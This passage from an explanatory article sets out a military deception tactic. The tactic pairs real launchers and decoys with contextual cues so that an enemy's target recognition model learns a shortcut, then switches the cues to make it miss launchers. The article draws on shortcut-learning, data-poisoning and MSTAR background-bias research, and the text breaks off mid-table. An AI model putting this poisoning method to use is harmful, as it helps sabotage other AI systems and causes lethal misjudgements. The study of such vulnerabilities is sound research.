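# Planting misleading context in an enemy's target recognition training data

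## What does it mean to plant a contextual cue?

To plant a contextual cue, a force would arrange its vehicles so that an enemy's target recognition model learns to recognise their surroundings, and would later change those surroundings. This form of deception has so far been described publicly only as an idea. A target recognition model is a trained program that finds or classifies military equipment in camera, thermal or radar images. Armed forces use such models to search more drone video and satellite imagery than people have time to watch. Engineers need many pictures of the other side's equipment to train a model, and in wartime the other side chooses where that equipment is seen. Planting a cue would exploit that control.

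A contextual cue is anything in an image, other than the vehicle's own form, that can suggest the vehicle's class, such as the ground, a net or another vehicle parked alongside. The cue is planted when the observed force has deliberately tied it to one class of equipment. The relevant published measurements come from accidental biases in image collections and from experiments on computers, so what an army could gain from planted cues in the field has to be inferred.

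### How engineers make a target recognition model

The work starts with collecting images, and researchers often make do with few. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a study of how image classifiers fail under real conditions, used one set of 289 vehicle images cut from three public videos from Ukraine, and another filmed at a military site in France and a testing facility in Norway. Wartime collections are far larger. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* (August 2026), described a collection of 5 million annotated battlefield frames called Avengers Labs. Most of the frames come from DELTA, the country's combat management system, and new ones arrive continuously. Thousands of daylight cameras and infrared sensors supply them, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology* (August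 2026). Engineers decide where each vehicle stands at a test site, but the enemy decides where its vehicles stand on the battlefield.

People then label the pictures, usually by drawing a box around each vehicle and writing down its class. Labelling is expensive. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the United States, awarded a labelling contract worth up to $708 million over at most seven years, according to Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA's $708 million AI training contract*. The agency also plans to improve how it converts its analysts' recorded observations into labels, according to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. Both kinds of label record what a person believed about a picture.

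Next comes training. The model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable weights. A training procedure changes the weights, step by step, to make this quantity small:

L(w) = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁; w), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ; w), yₙ)]

Here xᵢ is a training image, yᵢ its label, f(xᵢ; w) the network's output with weights w, and ℓ a penalty for disagreement between output and label. Each xᵢ includes the background, and nothing in the sum specifies which pixels the network should use. A detector must also place a box in the right spot, so its output depends on the vehicle's position but not necessarily on its shape. Engineers often start with a network that someone else has trained on other images. The *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026), for instance, adapted public models with civilian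 drone imagery before testing them on newly collected military scenes.

To find out whether the network has learned anything general, engineers test it on held-out images, which are kept out of training. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) divided pictures of 15 military vehicle classes into 360 for training, 150 for checks along the way and 432 for the final test. But if the held-out images come from the same collection as the training images, they contain the same contextual cues, and a network that relies on those cues will pass. The standard example is MSTAR, a widely used set of vehicle images from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which is carried on a moving platform and builds detailed ground images by day or night and through cloud. Researchers usually train on MSTAR images taken with the radar looking down at 17 degrees and test on images taken at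 15 degrees. For one T-72 tank, that means 232 training and 196 test images of the same vehicle. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf (2020), in *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, warned that the backgrounds are so strongly correlated that methods can score well with the target absent. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) reports the same problem in a newer and larger set, where accuracy was 63.3% with the vehicle removed.

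A model that passes is deployed in the field. The detection system trained on the Avengers frames processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. According to the Ukrainian ministry, it detects 70% of enemy targets in real time. Models trained on the same data also steer drones over the final stretch to a target chosen by an operator, and let other drones search an assigned area on their own.

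Fielded models go out of date, so engineers retrain them on newer imagery. Verdict (2024) reported that the US Navy had cut the time for updating its underwater target recognition from six months to a few days, and Seapower (2026) reported a company's statement that it had retrained models for ships at sea within hours. But Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that Ukraine, to protect its troops, releases the Avengers frames to outside developers only after a delay. The retraining window is the span of past imagery from which engineers train each new version, and anything the enemy wants the model to learn has to appear inside it.

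### Pairing and switch

Suppose a force has missile launchers and decoys, which are imitations meant to be mistaken for real equipment. The force knows that enemy drones photograph its positions every day. It always parks the real launchers under netting beside a fuel truck and leaves the decoys uncovered on open ground. Showing a class of equipment only with its planted cue is called the pairing.

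The enemy collects the pictures, labels them and trains a model. The model may learn what a launcher looks like. It may also learn that a net with a fuel truck next to it means "launcher", because that rule works in these pictures. Such a rule is called a shortcut, and it fails once the link between cue and class changes. The force makes this change, the switch, on the day of an attack, when it drives the launchers into the open without their trucks and puts decoys under the nets with a fuel truck beside each.

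The force hopes the enemy will miss its real equipment and strike decoys. *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025), a study of tampered training data in military object detection, points out that a detector first finds objects and then classifies them, and that an attacker can target either step. A launcher can therefore escape if the model draws no box around it, or draws a box but classifies the contents as a decoy. Either effect can be partial. A network that weighs shape and surroundings together might still find a bare launcher but give it a lower score, and the threshold set by its users determines whether that score raises an alert.

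Human checking protects better against false detections than against missed targets. GovCIO Media's *NGA Goes Big on Data Labeling Amid AI Development* reports that Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of NGA, told reporters that people would still have to verify detections by Maven, the Pentagon's main program for finding targets in imagery. A person who checks an alert can look at the decoy under the net and reject it. But if Maven misses a launcher, nobody checks it unless someone happens to be watching the same video.

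An older counterpart of this tactic targets human observers. *JP 3-13.4 MILDEC*, the US joint doctrine on military deception, lists conditioning an adversary to particular patterns of friendly behaviour as one function of deception. An army that holds noisy exercises near a border every spring, then crosses it one year, has used the same two phases on human analysts.

### What the enemy writes on the label

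The pairing determines what the pictures show but not how the enemy labels them, and the result depends heavily on what the enemy does with the decoys. Suppose the training set contains 1,000 pictures of real launchers and 1,000 of decoys, and the pairing holds in every picture.

If the labellers recognise the decoys and mark them as decoys, the rule "net and truck means launcher, open ground means decoy" is right on all 2,000 pictures. Its agreement rate, the share of training images in which the cue points to the correct class, is therefore 100%. After the switch, the rule is wrong about every vehicle. Good decoys also help the plan, because when the vehicles' shapes look alike, the network can tell the classes apart more easily by their surroundings. The plan is therefore most useful against an enemy whose analysts are good at spotting decoys, perhaps from closer photographs or from the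 wreckage after a strike. Analysts might also come to spot decoys by their setting. An analyst who has noticed that the decoys always stand in the open could begin to label blurred pictures on that basis, and the labels would then contain the shortcut before any network was trained on them.

If the labellers mistake the decoys for real launchers, all 2,000 pictures are labelled "launcher" and the model learns to associate both contexts with launchers. The switch then gains the force very little. A real launcher on open ground looks much like a thousand training pictures with that label, so nothing in the training data teaches the model to miss it. The force does benefit even without the switch, because the model learns the decoy's shape as a launcher's shape and the decoys should keep drawing fire in either setting.

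Real labelling would probably fall between these cases. If the labellers mistake a fraction q of the decoys for launchers, the cue agrees with the written labels in (1,000 + 1,000 × (1 − q)) / 2,000 of the pictures, which is 1 − q/2. Agreement is 85% if they mistake 30% of the decoys, and 50% if they mistake all of them, in which case the cue does not help predict the label.

The enemy may also leave the decoys out. If engineers discard those pictures, the model sees launchers under nets beside trucks, and ordinary scenes without launchers, so it learns to associate the cue with a target. After the switch, a bare launcher lacks the cue and a netted decoy has it, so the model may still miss the launcher and mistake the decoy for a target. However, it should rely on the cue less than in the first case, in which the labellers marked the decoys, because it can also use a launcher's shape to distinguish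 it from trees and trucks. If the engineers keep the decoy pictures but draw no boxes around the decoys, the outcome moves back towards that of the first case, because detector training normally treats whatever lies outside the boxes as background, and each decoy on open ground becomes an example of "nothing here".

The observed force would not know which of these it faced, and public descriptions of real datasets help little. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence lists tanks, artillery, air defence systems and infantry among the targets for Avengers Labs and does not mention decoys, but a website summary is poor evidence of how the labellers treat decoys.

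### Camouflage, ordinary decoys and data tampering

Pairing the launcher with netting, as in the example, differs from camouflage in one respect, because the enemy must detect the launcher under its net and, in the most favourable case, identify it correctly, hundreds of times. The U.S. Army field manual *Camouflage, Concealment, and Decoys* describes measures meant to keep an enemy from detecting or identifying troops and equipment. A net that hid the launcher completely would spoil the training pictures.

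An ordinary decoy, such as a fake launcher, works at the moment of attack by fooling the model or the pilot, and it requires no earlier interference with the model's training. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning between the training stage, when a model is learned, and the deployment stage, when it makes predictions about new data. Decoys normally act only at deployment, but in the plan described here they act at both stages, first as training examples and then as bait.

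That brings the plan close to what NIST calls data poisoning, in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. The plan is even closer to two subtypes of data poisoning. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker has no control over the labels. In a backdoor attack, the attacker puts a pattern into training samples and again into samples given to the model later. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that need control over both sets of samples. A planted cue is likewise present in training and at the switch, and the observed force writes none of the labels. However, nobody tampers with the enemy's files. The enemy took the photographs itself, they are authentic, and the labels may all be true, so guarding the database or checking the files for alterations would turn up nothing.

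Liezenga and colleagues study a related attack that uses conspicuous printed patches, which an opponent could attach to a real tank or building. They consider it unrealistic for an attacker to slip invisible noise into military imagery, because armed forces protect their data and cameras so strictly. Their attack still begins with someone poisoning a dataset, such as an open one that military developers download. Whitworth has warned more broadly that there are ["very clever adversaries out there that will confound some of the training data"]. He trusted veteran analysts to notice quickly and recalibrate the model. GovCIO Media does not report him naming a particular method that adversaries might use.

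### The network that learned the weather

Most people who have taken a machine learning course have heard a story in which a misleading cue got into the training data by accident. In the story, the US Army trained a neural network to find camouflaged tanks among trees. The network classified every held-out photograph correctly but did no better than chance on new ones. Someone then noticed that the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and those without on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather. In a version that the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles told in 2006, the two classes were real tanks and plywood cutouts, filmed on different days.

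The tank incident probably never happened. The writer Gwern collected decades of retellings in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and found no original source for any of them. The versions disagree about the decade, the country, the kind of camera, and whether the giveaway was cloud, shadow or how the film was developed. Jeff Kaufman searched separately for *Detecting Tanks* and noticed that even the earliest sources call the story a legend or possibly apocryphal.

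The rumour about the tank-detecting network seems to go back to a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. In an email reproduced in *Machine learning and unintended consequences*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, he recalled a talk he had heard at a meeting in Los Angeles about half a century earlier, on a network trained to detect tanks in a picture. He stood up and said that the picture with the tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the other on a cloudy day, and suggested that the network had only learned to tell bright from dim. He did not say that anyone checked. Gwern thinks the talk was about work that Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall published in 1964, and doubts that their system could have made this mistake, because it reduced the photographs to edges and discarded overall brightness. The Army then classified the final reports, so the rumour went unanswered.

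In a similar real case, the machine learning researcher Thomas Dietterich had students photograph 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time. Bubbles formed differently on different days, so they varied with the class of insect. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a map of the pixels behind its decisions showed that it was using the bubbles instead of the insects.

Gwern nonetheless thinks the danger is exaggerated. Engineers now routinely vary the brightness of training pictures at random, and they start from networks that already respond to edges and shapes, so a modern model would be unlikely to rely on the weather. This argument is weaker when the cue is a net or a fuel truck, which have edges and shapes of their own. Gwern also notes that a system that keeps learning tends to correct such errors, because each mistake provides a counterexample for the next version. A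 force that planted a cue and then switched it would therefore have to exploit the resulting errors before the enemy retrained.

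## Why would a network learn the surroundings instead of the vehicle?

A network can learn to rely on the surroundings even when its training works correctly. If a camouflage net and a fuel truck predict the label better than the blurred outline of the vehicle between them, even a perfect learner would rely on the net and the truck. Real networks also sometimes rely on an easy cue when the vehicle itself would predict the label better.

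### What a perfect learner would do

Suppose a learner must tell real launchers from decoys. It sees equal numbers of each, and every picture offers two clues, the visible form of the vehicle and its context. Suppose also that the clues err independently, so that a misleading context is no more common in pictures where the vehicle is hard to make out. The most accurate rule then gives each clue a weight equal to its log-odds:

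w = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the probability that the clue is right. A clue that is right half the time has a weight of zero. The rule adds the weight if the clue points to "launcher" and subtracts it if the clue points to "decoy", and the sign of the total determines the answer.

If the view of the vehicle is right 80% of the time and the context 95%, their weights are 1.39 and 2.94. Because the context has the larger weight, the rule follows it whenever the two clues conflict. It gives a vehicle that looks like a launcher but stands in a decoy's setting only a 17% chance of being a launcher. The rule scores 95% on the training pictures, but after a full reversal of the pairing, it scores 5% because the context is right only that often. A rule that used only the vehicle would have scored 80% in both cases, but the training data gave no reason to prefer it.

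If the view of the vehicle is sharper and right 99% of the time, its weight is 4.60. The rule then follows the vehicle whenever the two clues conflict, and accuracy stays at 99% after the reversal. The context still affects the model's confidence, however. The rule puts the probability of a launcher above 99.9% when both clues point to one, but at only 84% when the context points the other way. With an alert threshold of 90%, the model would have flagged 94% of launcher pictures before the reversal (0.99 × 0.95) and 5% after it (0.99 × 0.05), even though it still classified nearly all of them correctly.

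A planted cue therefore has the most influence when the imagery is distant, blurred or obstructed, because the weight of the vehicle's form then shrinks towards zero. A good decoy also reduces that weight, at any distance. Several independent views of the same vehicle counteract the cue because their weights add up. Three views that are each right 80% of the time have a combined weight of 4.16 when they agree, which is enough to outweigh the context. But successive frames of one drone video share the same haze and angle, so they add much less.

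The formula also shows why a strict pairing matters. The cue's weight rises from 2.94 at an agreement rate of 95% to 6.91 at 99.9%, and grows without limit as the rate approaches 100%. If the cue is never wrong in the training data, there are no examples to teach the network to favor the vehicle when the two conflict.

### Why held-out pictures do not expose the shortcut

Engineers who compared the two rules on held-out images from the same collection would wrongly choose the context rule, because it would score 95% and the vehicle rule 80%. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) gives a mathematical version of this trade-off, in which relying on a misleading feature can improve a model's results on new data from the same source.

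*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses pictures of stars and moons to show the problem. In the training set, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. A small network easily classified new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes to other places, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned the locations. At least three rules fit the original pictures: shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Test pictures from the same source fit all these rules too, so a network's score on them can't show which rule it learned.

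A network's design can rule out a particular shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have used location in this way, because it applies the same filters at every position in the image. It could still use a net or a truck as a shortcut, since it can detect them with the same kind of filters as a launcher.

Testing a network on pictures from new places can reveal that it has learned the surroundings. Geirhos and colleagues describe a model that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its prediction. To run a similar test, an army would need pictures of enemy launchers in settings the enemy had not chosen, which are hard to get in wartime.

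Many researchers call such a link a spurious correlation. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) defines this as a non-causal correlation in the training data that changes in the test data. In the hospital case, the correlation changed because somebody happened to use the model elsewhere, but a force that had planted the cue would choose when it changed.

### Simple cues and complex ones

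So far the learner has weighed its clues correctly. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested whether real networks do the same. They stacked a handwritten digit on top of a small photograph, always a zero above a car and a one above a truck, and trained four standard image networks to tell the two kinds apart. They then shuffled either the digits or the photographs among the pictures. The networks' outputs no longer related to the labels when the digits were shuffled, but hardly changed when the photographs were, so the networks were using only the digit. The vehicles were learnable, since one of the four networks reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

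The digit in this experiment was never wrong, so an ideal learner would have followed it too. Another experiment by Shah and colleagues shows a difference between real networks and an ideal learner. Each example was a list of 50 numbers. One number predicted the label correctly 95% of the time, based only on whether it was above or below a single cut-off. Each of the others was right 100% of the time, but the two classes alternated along it in seven bands, so a network needed several cut-offs to use it. An ideal learner would score 100%. The networks scored about 95% and relied entirely on the simple number, although the same networks reached 100% once the researchers had removed it. This tendency to use the simplest workable rule is known as simplicity bias.

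Banded numbers are very different from images of launchers. Shah and colleagues hypothesise that misleading cues in real images tend to be simple. This is plausible for the texture of a net or the colour of bare ground, compared with the form of a vehicle seen from many angles, but their experiments do not test it on such images.

### How an easy cue starves the rest of training

A network can learn the surroundings instead of the vehicle partly because training changes it less as its errors shrink. Under cross-entropy, the usual penalty for classification, a picture pushes on the network's output with a strength of 1 − c, where c is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. An untrained network that rates both labels at 50% gets a push of 0.5 from every picture. Once an easy cue in the surroundings has raised c to 99%, the same picture gives a push of only 0.01. The vehicle's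 form is still in the picture, but the push to learn it is now a fiftieth as strong.

Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) formally defined this effect in *Gradient Starvation* and proved that it occurs in a simplified network with two features of unequal strength. They also demonstrated it on points in a plane, divided into two classes that only a curved line could separate. When they shifted the points slightly, so that horizontal position alone was just enough to separate the classes, the network stopped using vertical position almost entirely. Neither longer training nor several standard remedies for overfitting corrected this.

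In an experiment with portraits, ordinary training left much of the information in the pictures unused. The task was to tell blond hair from dark, and blond men made up only 0.85% of the training pictures. Ordinary training gave 94.6% accuracy on average but 40.4% on the group it classified least accurately. Training on the same pictures with a different penalty on the network's outputs gave 83.2% on that group. A better-known test with coloured digits is weaker evidence. Colour matched the label 80% to 90% of the time in training and 10% of the time in the test, and accuracy fell from 91.1% to 23.7%. But a quarter of the labels in that set are deliberately wrong, so digit shape can be right at most 75% of the time, and an ideal learner would also have followed the colour.

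Exceptions to the pairing limit the starvation. Suppose a network trains on 1,000 pictures with an agreement rate of 95% and so far uses only the cue. The 950 pictures in which the cue is right push its weight up, and the 50 exceptions push it down. The two groups balance when the network is 95% confident in the cue, because 950 × 0.05 and 50 × 0.95 both equal 47.5. The cue's log-odds weight is then 2.94, the same as the ideal learner's. But if the vehicle's form is always right, both groups still push the network towards using it. Their total push towards the form is 95, down from 500 at the start of training, and half of it comes from the 50 exceptions. At an agreement rate of 99.9%, the total is only 2.

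In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) derive the same resting point for the cue in an idealised network. The label depends on whether two inputs are equal or different, so neither predicts it alone, while a third input, the cue, predicts it directly except in a small share of cases. They prove that the network learns the cue first, and exponentially fast. If the exceptions are rare enough, its accuracy tends to 100% on the ordinary cases and to zero on the exceptions, even after enough training to learn the true rule if the cue were absent. In simulations with a large enough share of exceptions, the network eventually learned the true rule using separate neurons, but it also kept the cue.

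The proof covers only a small network trained by plain stochastic gradient descent, the basic method for adjusting weights. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) found that Adam, a popular alternative, learned more of the true features and relied less on the spurious ones in a synthetic task. But Pezeshki and colleagues saw no improvement when they tried Adam on their scattered points, so switching methods does not reliably solve the problem.

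*When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same mechanism. Once a network has learned the shortcut thoroughly, the pictures that fit it add little to further training, so the few contrary pictures make up a growing share of the remaining training signal. In capable models, according to the paper, this signal can be strong enough to shift the network to the more robust feature. A network that had learned a planted cue could therefore stop relying on it if some pictures broke the pairing between cue and vehicle.

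An experiment with coloured borders suggests how much a leak would matter. Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, put a border around small photographs of ten kinds of object, with one colour for each kind, and varied how often the colour was correct. They then tested the network on photographs without borders:

| Agreement rate in training | Accuracy without borders |
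|---|---|
| 50% | 78.2% |
| 80% | 74.8% |
| 95% | 58.5% |
| 100% | 10.2% |

Guessing would give 10%, so the network learned nothing usable about the objects when the cue had no exceptions, while a 5% exception rate preserved most of that knowledge. The main network was small, with about 288,000 weights. The test removed the cue instead of reversing it. A reversal would probably have done more harm at 95%, because the border would have pointed to the wrong answer. The steep drop between 95% and 100% means that photographs of a few launchers in the open could undo much of the deception's effect, provided that the enemy labelled them correctly.

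### Reliable cues and easy cues

A network can favor a less reliable cue over a more reliable one if the less reliable cue is much easier to pick up. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity from its availability. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label, which is p in the log-odds formula. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the image, and the formula does not include it.

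In one experiment, researchers drew images that each contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape partly predicted the image's class. They trained ResNet-18, a widely used image network, on these images and compared it with the statistically best classifier for the same data. When both shapes were equally reliable, the network relied more on the circle as its size increased. When the circle was much larger than the square, the network relied on it more than the best classifier did, even if the circle was less reliable.

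The effect also appears in photographs. Hermann and colleagues trained the same type of network to classify birds as water birds or land birds. They kept the bird itself 99% reliable as a clue and varied how often the background matched. This resembles the sharp view in the launcher example, where the ideal learner relies on the vehicle whenever it conflicts with the surroundings. But as the background became more predictive, the network's accuracy on pictures where bird and background disagreed fell much further than an ideal classifier's would have. Accuracy recovered somewhat when the researchers enlarged the bird, removed patches of background or took out the background's colour.

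In overhead imagery the vehicle is usually small and the ground fills most of the frame, so on this evidence the ground should be highly available. The high background-only scores on radar images also suggest this. A camouflage net covers at least as many pixels as the vehicle beneath it. But Hermann and colleagues did not study aerial pictures or detectors, and a detector that focuses on one small region may use much less of the surroundings than a classifier that processes the whole image.

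A stricter pairing probably makes the cue easier to learn as well as more reliable. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a related measure of availability rose with the correlation between shortcut and label. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, again in a simplified model, that a misleading feature is learned faster early in training when it is both frequent and stronger than the true one.

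Starting from a network already trained on other images, which Gwern counts as a safeguard, gives less protection than it might seem to. Hermann and colleagues found that changing the background also shifted the behaviour of networks previously trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) tested the order of training, using textures laid over small photographs. Networks first trained on pictures in which the texture was an unreliable clue to the label later relied on it less, or took longer to start relying on it. But further training on pictures in which the texture did predict the label could quickly wipe out this benefit. An army does this kind of further training when it adapts a sound public model to battlefield frames, so if the enemy has consistently paired a vehicle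 with particular surroundings in those frames, the protection from the earlier training may not last. In the same experiments, degrading the pictures did not help as long as the texture still predicted the label.

### What more pictures would change

Ukraine's collection of 5 million frames raises the question of whether sheer quantity defeats a shortcut. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, answer it by treating learning as data compression. A learner that wants to record all the labels as briefly as possible pays once to describe its rule, and then pays for each label that the rule predicts badly:

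total cost = L + N × D

The total description length is L + ND bits, where L is the length of the rule in bits, N is the number of pictures, and D is the average number of extra bits per label. A simple cue has a small L, so it gives the smaller total when there are few pictures. As N grows, ND comes to outweigh L, and the more accurate rule gives the smaller total because its D is smaller.

Suppose a rule based on the vehicle's form is always right but takes 10,000 more bits to describe than a rule based on the net. If the net rule is right 95% of the time, it needs about 0.29 extra bits per label to correct its errors, so the vehicle rule gives a shorter total description of the labels after roughly 35,000 pictures. If the net rule is right 99% of the time, this takes about 124,000 pictures. If the net rule is always right, the vehicle rule never gives the shorter description, because additional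 pictures provide no evidence against the net rule. The 10,000 bits is an invented figure, and nobody has measured the real one for a launcher, but the pattern does not depend on it.

More data can also help the deceiver. Marty and colleagues point out that a learner with enough pictures will move from the robust rule to a complicated environmental cue if that cue predicts the labels better. They tested this with coloured digits carrying small watermarks. The colour was a simple cue, while the watermarks came from a bank of patterns that a network had to memorise. The networks moved between features in the order that the theory predicted. For a planted pairing, this suggests that a plain cue such as bare ground would work best against an enemy with few pictures. A model would need a large collection to learn an intricate cue, such as a particular arrangement of support vehicles, and that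 cue would also have to predict the label better than the visible form of the launcher.

### How faint a cue can be

An observed force might also reveal its equipment through differences that nobody notices, and a network could learn those too. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) trained a network to tell which of three huge collections of internet images a picture came from, though all three were meant to be broad and varied. The network was right on 84.7% of held-out pictures, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty machine learning researchers tried the same task, with unlimited time and free access to labelled examples, and averaged 45.4%.

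The differences between the collections went beyond fine technical traces, such as those left by image compression. When Liu and He blurred the pictures heavily before training and testing, accuracy was still 78.1%, and at 32 by 32 pixels it was 68.4%. A tiny network with about 7,000 weights reached 72.4%. Random cropping and similar alterations to the training pictures, which engineers use to make models more robust, raised accuracy. As a control, Liu and He split a single collection at random into three and trained a network to tell the parts apart. It could memorise the training pictures but scored about 33% on new ones, no better than guessing, so the networks in the main experiment must have found real differences between the collections.

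An analyst who sees nothing odd about the settings in a set of launcher pictures therefore has weak grounds for confidence. If the real launchers belong to one unit and the decoys to another, their pictures may differ in terrain, season, time of day or the way the crews park, even if the force planned none of it. But the networks of Liu and He had a million pictures from each collection and could predict the label only from differences between the collections. A target recognition model can also use the vehicle itself, and the experiments with circles and birds suggest that a cue must be easy to extract, as well as informative, for the model to rely on it instead of a vehicle in plain view.

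## Do target recognition models already depend on background?

Networks trained on the standard public radar images do depend on background. Each vehicle in these collections stood on its own patch of ground, so the ground accidentally became a cue to the vehicle's identity. The collections therefore provide a natural experiment on how readily a network learns such a cue and how much its performance drops when the ground changes.

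### Ten vehicles on grass

MSTAR, the radar set with the strongly correlated backgrounds, is short for Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition. The US Air Force Research Laboratory and the defence research agency DARPA produced it in the 1990s. Its public part shows ten types of vehicle from the air, including the T-72 tank, the ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun and the ZIL-131 truck. Each vehicle is in the middle of a small image, on flat grassland. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than half of all studies of target recognition in radar images still rely on MSTAR. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) says that only a well-trained eye can pick out the subtle differences between such images, so a person would be unlikely to notice details in the grass that reveal the vehicle type.

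Clutter is the radar term for everything around the vehicle and its shadow. In *SARATR-X*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) attribute models' reliance on clutter in MSTAR to a strong correlation between a vehicle's class and the place where the radar recorded it. Vegetation reflects radar differently depending on its height, density and water content, so two patches of grass that look the same to a person can differ in a radar image. The usual test images show ground similar to that in the training images, so they do not expose this reliance. The explanation is plausible but hard to confirm because details of how the images were collected are not public.

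One part of the giveaway is measurable. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, calculated how much brighter each vehicle was than its clutter:

signal-to-clutter ratio = 20 × log₁₀(mean brightness of vehicle / mean brightness of clutter)

The ratio varied from class to class, in nearly the same way in the training and test images. To test whether networks used it, the researchers randomly rescaled the clutter so that the ratio fell within the same narrow range for every class. The networks then relied less on the clutter. Networks with many weights still relied on it considerably, probably because rescaling changes the clutter's brightness but not its texture.

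### What remains when the vehicle is gone

*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, by Mousa Shaya, measures how much a network can learn from the background alone. Shaya blacked out a central square in every MSTAR image and trained ConvNeXt-Small, a modern image network, on the rest. The images are 128 pixels wide, so a 96-pixel square left a frame 16 pixels wide. The network still identified the vehicle correctly in 73.3% of test images, compared with 10% for guessing. Shrinking the square to 64 pixels raised accuracy only to 74.9%, so the information must be spread through the background rather than concentrated next to the vehicle. A small network trained from scratch reached 39.9% on a frame only eight pixels wide.

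In two studies, networks also did well with only the vehicle and its immediate surroundings. ConvNeXt scored 99.1% on whole images and 98.5% on just the central 64-pixel square. In *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer*, Dong, Han and colleagues (2023) found that two older networks did worse on MSTAR as more of the background was left visible. The two studies disagree about whether the clutter helps or hurts a little.

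Shaya trained a separate network for each kind of image, so the network that scored 73.3% on images with blacked-out vehicles had only clutter to learn from. Its score measures how much information about the class the clutter contains, but a network trained on whole images could in principle ignore that information. To find out what such a network uses, researchers have to train it normally and then test it on altered images.

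Radar researchers have been doing this or something similar for two decades, and Shaya recounts the history. Schumacher and colleagues reported in 2004 and 2005 that several recognition methods scored well on MSTAR by exploiting clutter shared between training and test images, and they warned against assuming the same performance in real conditions. In 2018, Zhou and colleagues trained a network on clutter alone, and it reached over 40% accuracy. The same year, Heiligers and Huizing mapped which pixels influenced a network with 97.6% accuracy and found that it relied on clutter for six of the ten classes. Belloni and colleagues (2021) found that removing the clutter from images after training cut accuracy from 98% to 33%, while removing the vehicle cut it to 27%. When Geng and colleagues (2023) replaced the clutter in test images with other clutter, accuracy dropped to between 50% and 60%.

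The last of these experiments comes closest to a switch, because the vehicle stays intact and only its surroundings change. Belloni and colleagues' results probably overstate the dependence, since a network that has never seen a blanked-out region can fail because of the blank itself. Meivar and Avidan (2026) showed this with everyday photographs in *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free*. They covered everything except one object with plain grey and compared the networks' internal descriptions of the object before and after. The networks treated the grey as a setting. Where it caused a mistake, the object's description had become more like those of objects on plain backgrounds than like those of its own class.

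Li and colleagues (2023) used a more systematic method, although it also involves unfamiliar images. They divided the credit for each correct answer among the vehicle, its radar shadow and the clutter, using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint result among players. They replaced the three regions with noise in every possible combination and recorded the network's score for the correct class, v. The credit for the clutter is:

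φ(C) = ⅓[v(C) − v(∅)] + ⅙[v(C,T) − v(T)] + ⅙[v(C,S) − v(S)] + ⅓[v(C,T,S) − v(T,S)]

C is the clutter, T the target vehicle, S the shadow, and ∅ an image in which noise has replaced all three. Each bracket is the gain from restoring the clutter when the regions listed after the minus sign are already visible. The fractions average this gain over every order in which the regions can be restored.

In the eight networks that Li and colleagues examined, the clutter received between 27% and 50% of the credit, and in four of them it received more than the vehicle. All eight still scored above 92% on the test images. In one small network, the clutter's share rose early in training, as expected if the clutter was the simpler cue. In the same network, the vehicle received negative credit in the four classes where it stood out least from the clutter, meaning that restoring the vehicle tended to lower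 the score for the correct answer.

### A larger collection and new ground

A network might stop depending on the ground if each vehicle appeared in several places. Liu and colleagues at China's National University of Defense Technology built ATRNet-STAR partly because MSTAR has only a single grass setting. A drone carried the radar over 40 types of civilian vehicle, from small cars to lorries, in a city, a factory area and woodland, and on sandstone and bare soil. The public release has 97,375 images in the format that Shaya used. Because the vehicles are not centred, Shaya placed an 80-pixel square over each one and added a control in which the network received only the square's position.

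There are two official ways of dividing the images. The standard split assigns 70% to training and 30% to testing at random, so both parts include all five scenes. The other trains on sandstone and bare soil and tests on the city, the factory and the woodland. Shaya's networks achieved the following accuracy, with guessing at 2.5%:

| Input | Standard random split | Unused images from the training scenes | New scenes |
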